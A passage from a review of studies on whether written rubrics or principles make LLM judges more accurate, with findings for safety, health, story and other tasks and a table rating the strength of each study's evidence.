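Some of the largest gains over a judge given no principles come from safety tasks. A rubric helped two of the three small judges that Jayarao and colleagues tested, probably because it settled whether a refusal should beat a detailed answer to a dangerous request. On *RubricBench*, human-written criteria also helped greatly, but DeepSeek-v3.2's own criteria didn't. On votes like LMArena's, which tend to go against refusals, a rubric that rewards proper refusals would probably lower the judge's accuracy.

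Mukherjee and colleagues also tested judges on answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When picking the better of two answers, judges agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.445) much more than with people (0.128). When three judges scored single answers, their scores initially varied about a third as much as people's. After fine-tuning, they varied about as much, but their average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Judges have plenty of room to improve on health answers, but neither this study nor Han and Kim's health experiment included an unaided judge, so we can't tell from them whether a rubric would help.

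Murugadoss and colleagues found that detailed instructions helped most on a collection of stories. This is weak evidence about preferences, since the judges scored stories one at a time instead of choosing between two.

### Effects by type of task

The table separates studies that measured a gain over the same judge without guidance from studies that made a different comparison. Strength refers to how well each study shows a rubric's effect on the task, not the study's overall quality.

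| Type of task | Direction of effect | Study | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat and mixed prompts | Close to zero | Roy and colleagues | Strong: three judges, four datasets, held-out pairs |
| Code | Up 4.0 points with guidance alone, 5.9 with criteria as well | Li and colleagues, *CriterAlign* | Fairly strong: 3,785 held-out pairs, but no error bars and an uncertain baseline prompt |
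| Safety | Up 11 to 13 points for two small judges, down 4 for the smallest | Jayarao and colleagues | Moderate: includes an unaided judge, but the rubrics may fit the benchmark |
| Prompts with several or implied demands | Up 25 to 46 points with human-written criteria | *RubricBench* | Moderate: includes unaided judges, but many pairs were chosen to mislead them |
| Checkable instructions | Close to zero with the judge's own principles | *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* | Moderate: includes unaided judges, but only two of them |
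| Checkable instructions | Hard rules more accurate than principles; gain not measured | Liu and Wang | Indirect: compares kinds of criteria |
| Fluency, tone and local fit | Up about 1 point when the judge sees both answers | Whitehouse and colleagues | Moderate: eight judges, but a small effect |
| Individual taste | No gain from written personas for a large judge; past choices help | Ryan and colleagues | Moderate: held-out pairs, but few examples per person |
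| Legal work | Rubric scoring worse than comparison; gain not measured | Yang and colleagues, *JUDGMENTBENCH* | Indirect: the rubric replaces comparison |
| Research plans | Experts approve most criteria; gain not measured | Goel and colleagues | Indirect: compares models with experts |
| Cultural and health questions | Judges closer to people on verifiable qualities; gain not measured | Mukherjee and colleagues | Indirect: compares judges with people |
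| Stories | Slightly closer to human scores with a detailed rubric | Murugadoss and colleagues | Weak: single scores, older models |
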